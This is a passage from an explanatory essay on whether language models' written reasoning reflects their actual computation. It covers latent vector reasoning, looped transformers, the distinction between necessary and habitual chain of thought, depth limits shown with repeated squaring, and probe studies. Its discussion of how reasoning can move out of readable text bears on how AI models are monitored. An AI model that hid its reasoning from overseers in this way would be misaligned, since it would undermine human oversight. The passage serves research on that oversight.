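The four claims about written steps apply differently to these vectors. The computational claim carries over, with vectors in place of intermediate tokens. The causal claim has to be tested by experiment, as with text, and the one test described here found little effect. The constitutive claim becomes easier to defend because these vectors are activations of the network, so showing that they can be part of the model's reasoning doesn't require the extended-mind argument. The descriptive claim no longer applies, since a vector is not a statement that could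 be true or false.

Reasoning without written steps is also harder to study by experiment. Researchers can alter a carried digit in a written sum and predict the new answer, but to do the same with vectors they must first find out how the network encodes the carry. They can swap vectors or add noise to them, but making a change with a known meaning is much harder. Written steps can also be given to another model, while one network's vectors are generally useless to a network with different weights.

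The vectors can hold reasoning that affects the reply, although a person couldn't follow that reasoning by looking at them. Whether they do so in a given model depends on whether later passes use what the vectors contain. Having room for 65,536 bits is not evidence that later passes use them.

### When the inside of a pass matters again

When a model solves a problem in a single pass, its reply doesn't show how it did so. The only relevant evidence is what the network computes between the question and the answer. The same is true of a looped transformer, except that researchers have to follow the computation through all its rounds.

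The reply therefore applies only to particular models and problems. AISI's earlier models needed written working to solve a contest problem that takes a student about 20 minutes, if they could solve it at all, so a critic would have been wrong to look for their method inside a single forward pass. If Astra answers the same problem without written working, the critic is right to look there.

Those cases don't automatically support the sceptic, however. Nikankin and colleagues found their bag of heuristics in much smaller models doing sums with numbers up to 1,000. It would be rash to assume that a pass that solves a 40-minute contest problem works the same way, especially since researchers have already found chains of inference, such as the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin, inside single passes of older models. Finding out how Astra solves such problems would require examining its internal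 computation.

In everyday use, a model often writes a chain for a problem it could have solved directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. If a model tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to, neither the text nor the model's ability to answer in a single pass shows how it got the answer. To find out, researchers need the kinds of intervention described earlier.

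### What still has to go through tokens

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, however well it learns to use them. This limit hardly matters in practice for problems like tracking the five shuffled objects, because combining swaps in pairs takes few layers. Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind.

One example is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large number, and doing the same to the result 10,000 times. If the divisor is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows how to get the final result much faster than by doing the squarings in order, and some cryptographic puzzles depend on this.

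Even on the very generous assumption that a network could do one squaring per layer, a 60-layer model would need at least 167 passes and a 120-layer model at least 84. The 120-layer model would therefore still have to pass an intermediate result through the text 83 times. If the divisor has 2,048 bits, each result takes at least 124 tokens to write at 16.6 bits per token, so the model would have to write more than 10,000 tokens, however well it had been trained.

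Few people ask a chatbot to do this, but long calculations, searches and simulations can have the same structure. Hashim takes Pachocki's figure to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. That follows from the depth limit for sufficiently long problems, but not for shorter ones, because Astra may be able to do far more reasoning within its layers than GPT-4 could.

There is also some direct evidence that models don't work out everything in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations while the model was still writing. On mathematics and logic problems, the probes tended to become confident only near the end of the chain. This doesn't prove that the answer was absent earlier, because a probe can miss information in a form it wasn't trained to recognise. But if the model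 had already computed the answer before writing the first step, the probes would probably have found it early more often.

Even with the depth limit, the intermediate results need not be in words. A model trained like Coconut could pass on the 83 intermediate squares as vectors, and one that looped as often as InfiLoop could do all 10,000 squarings before writing anything.
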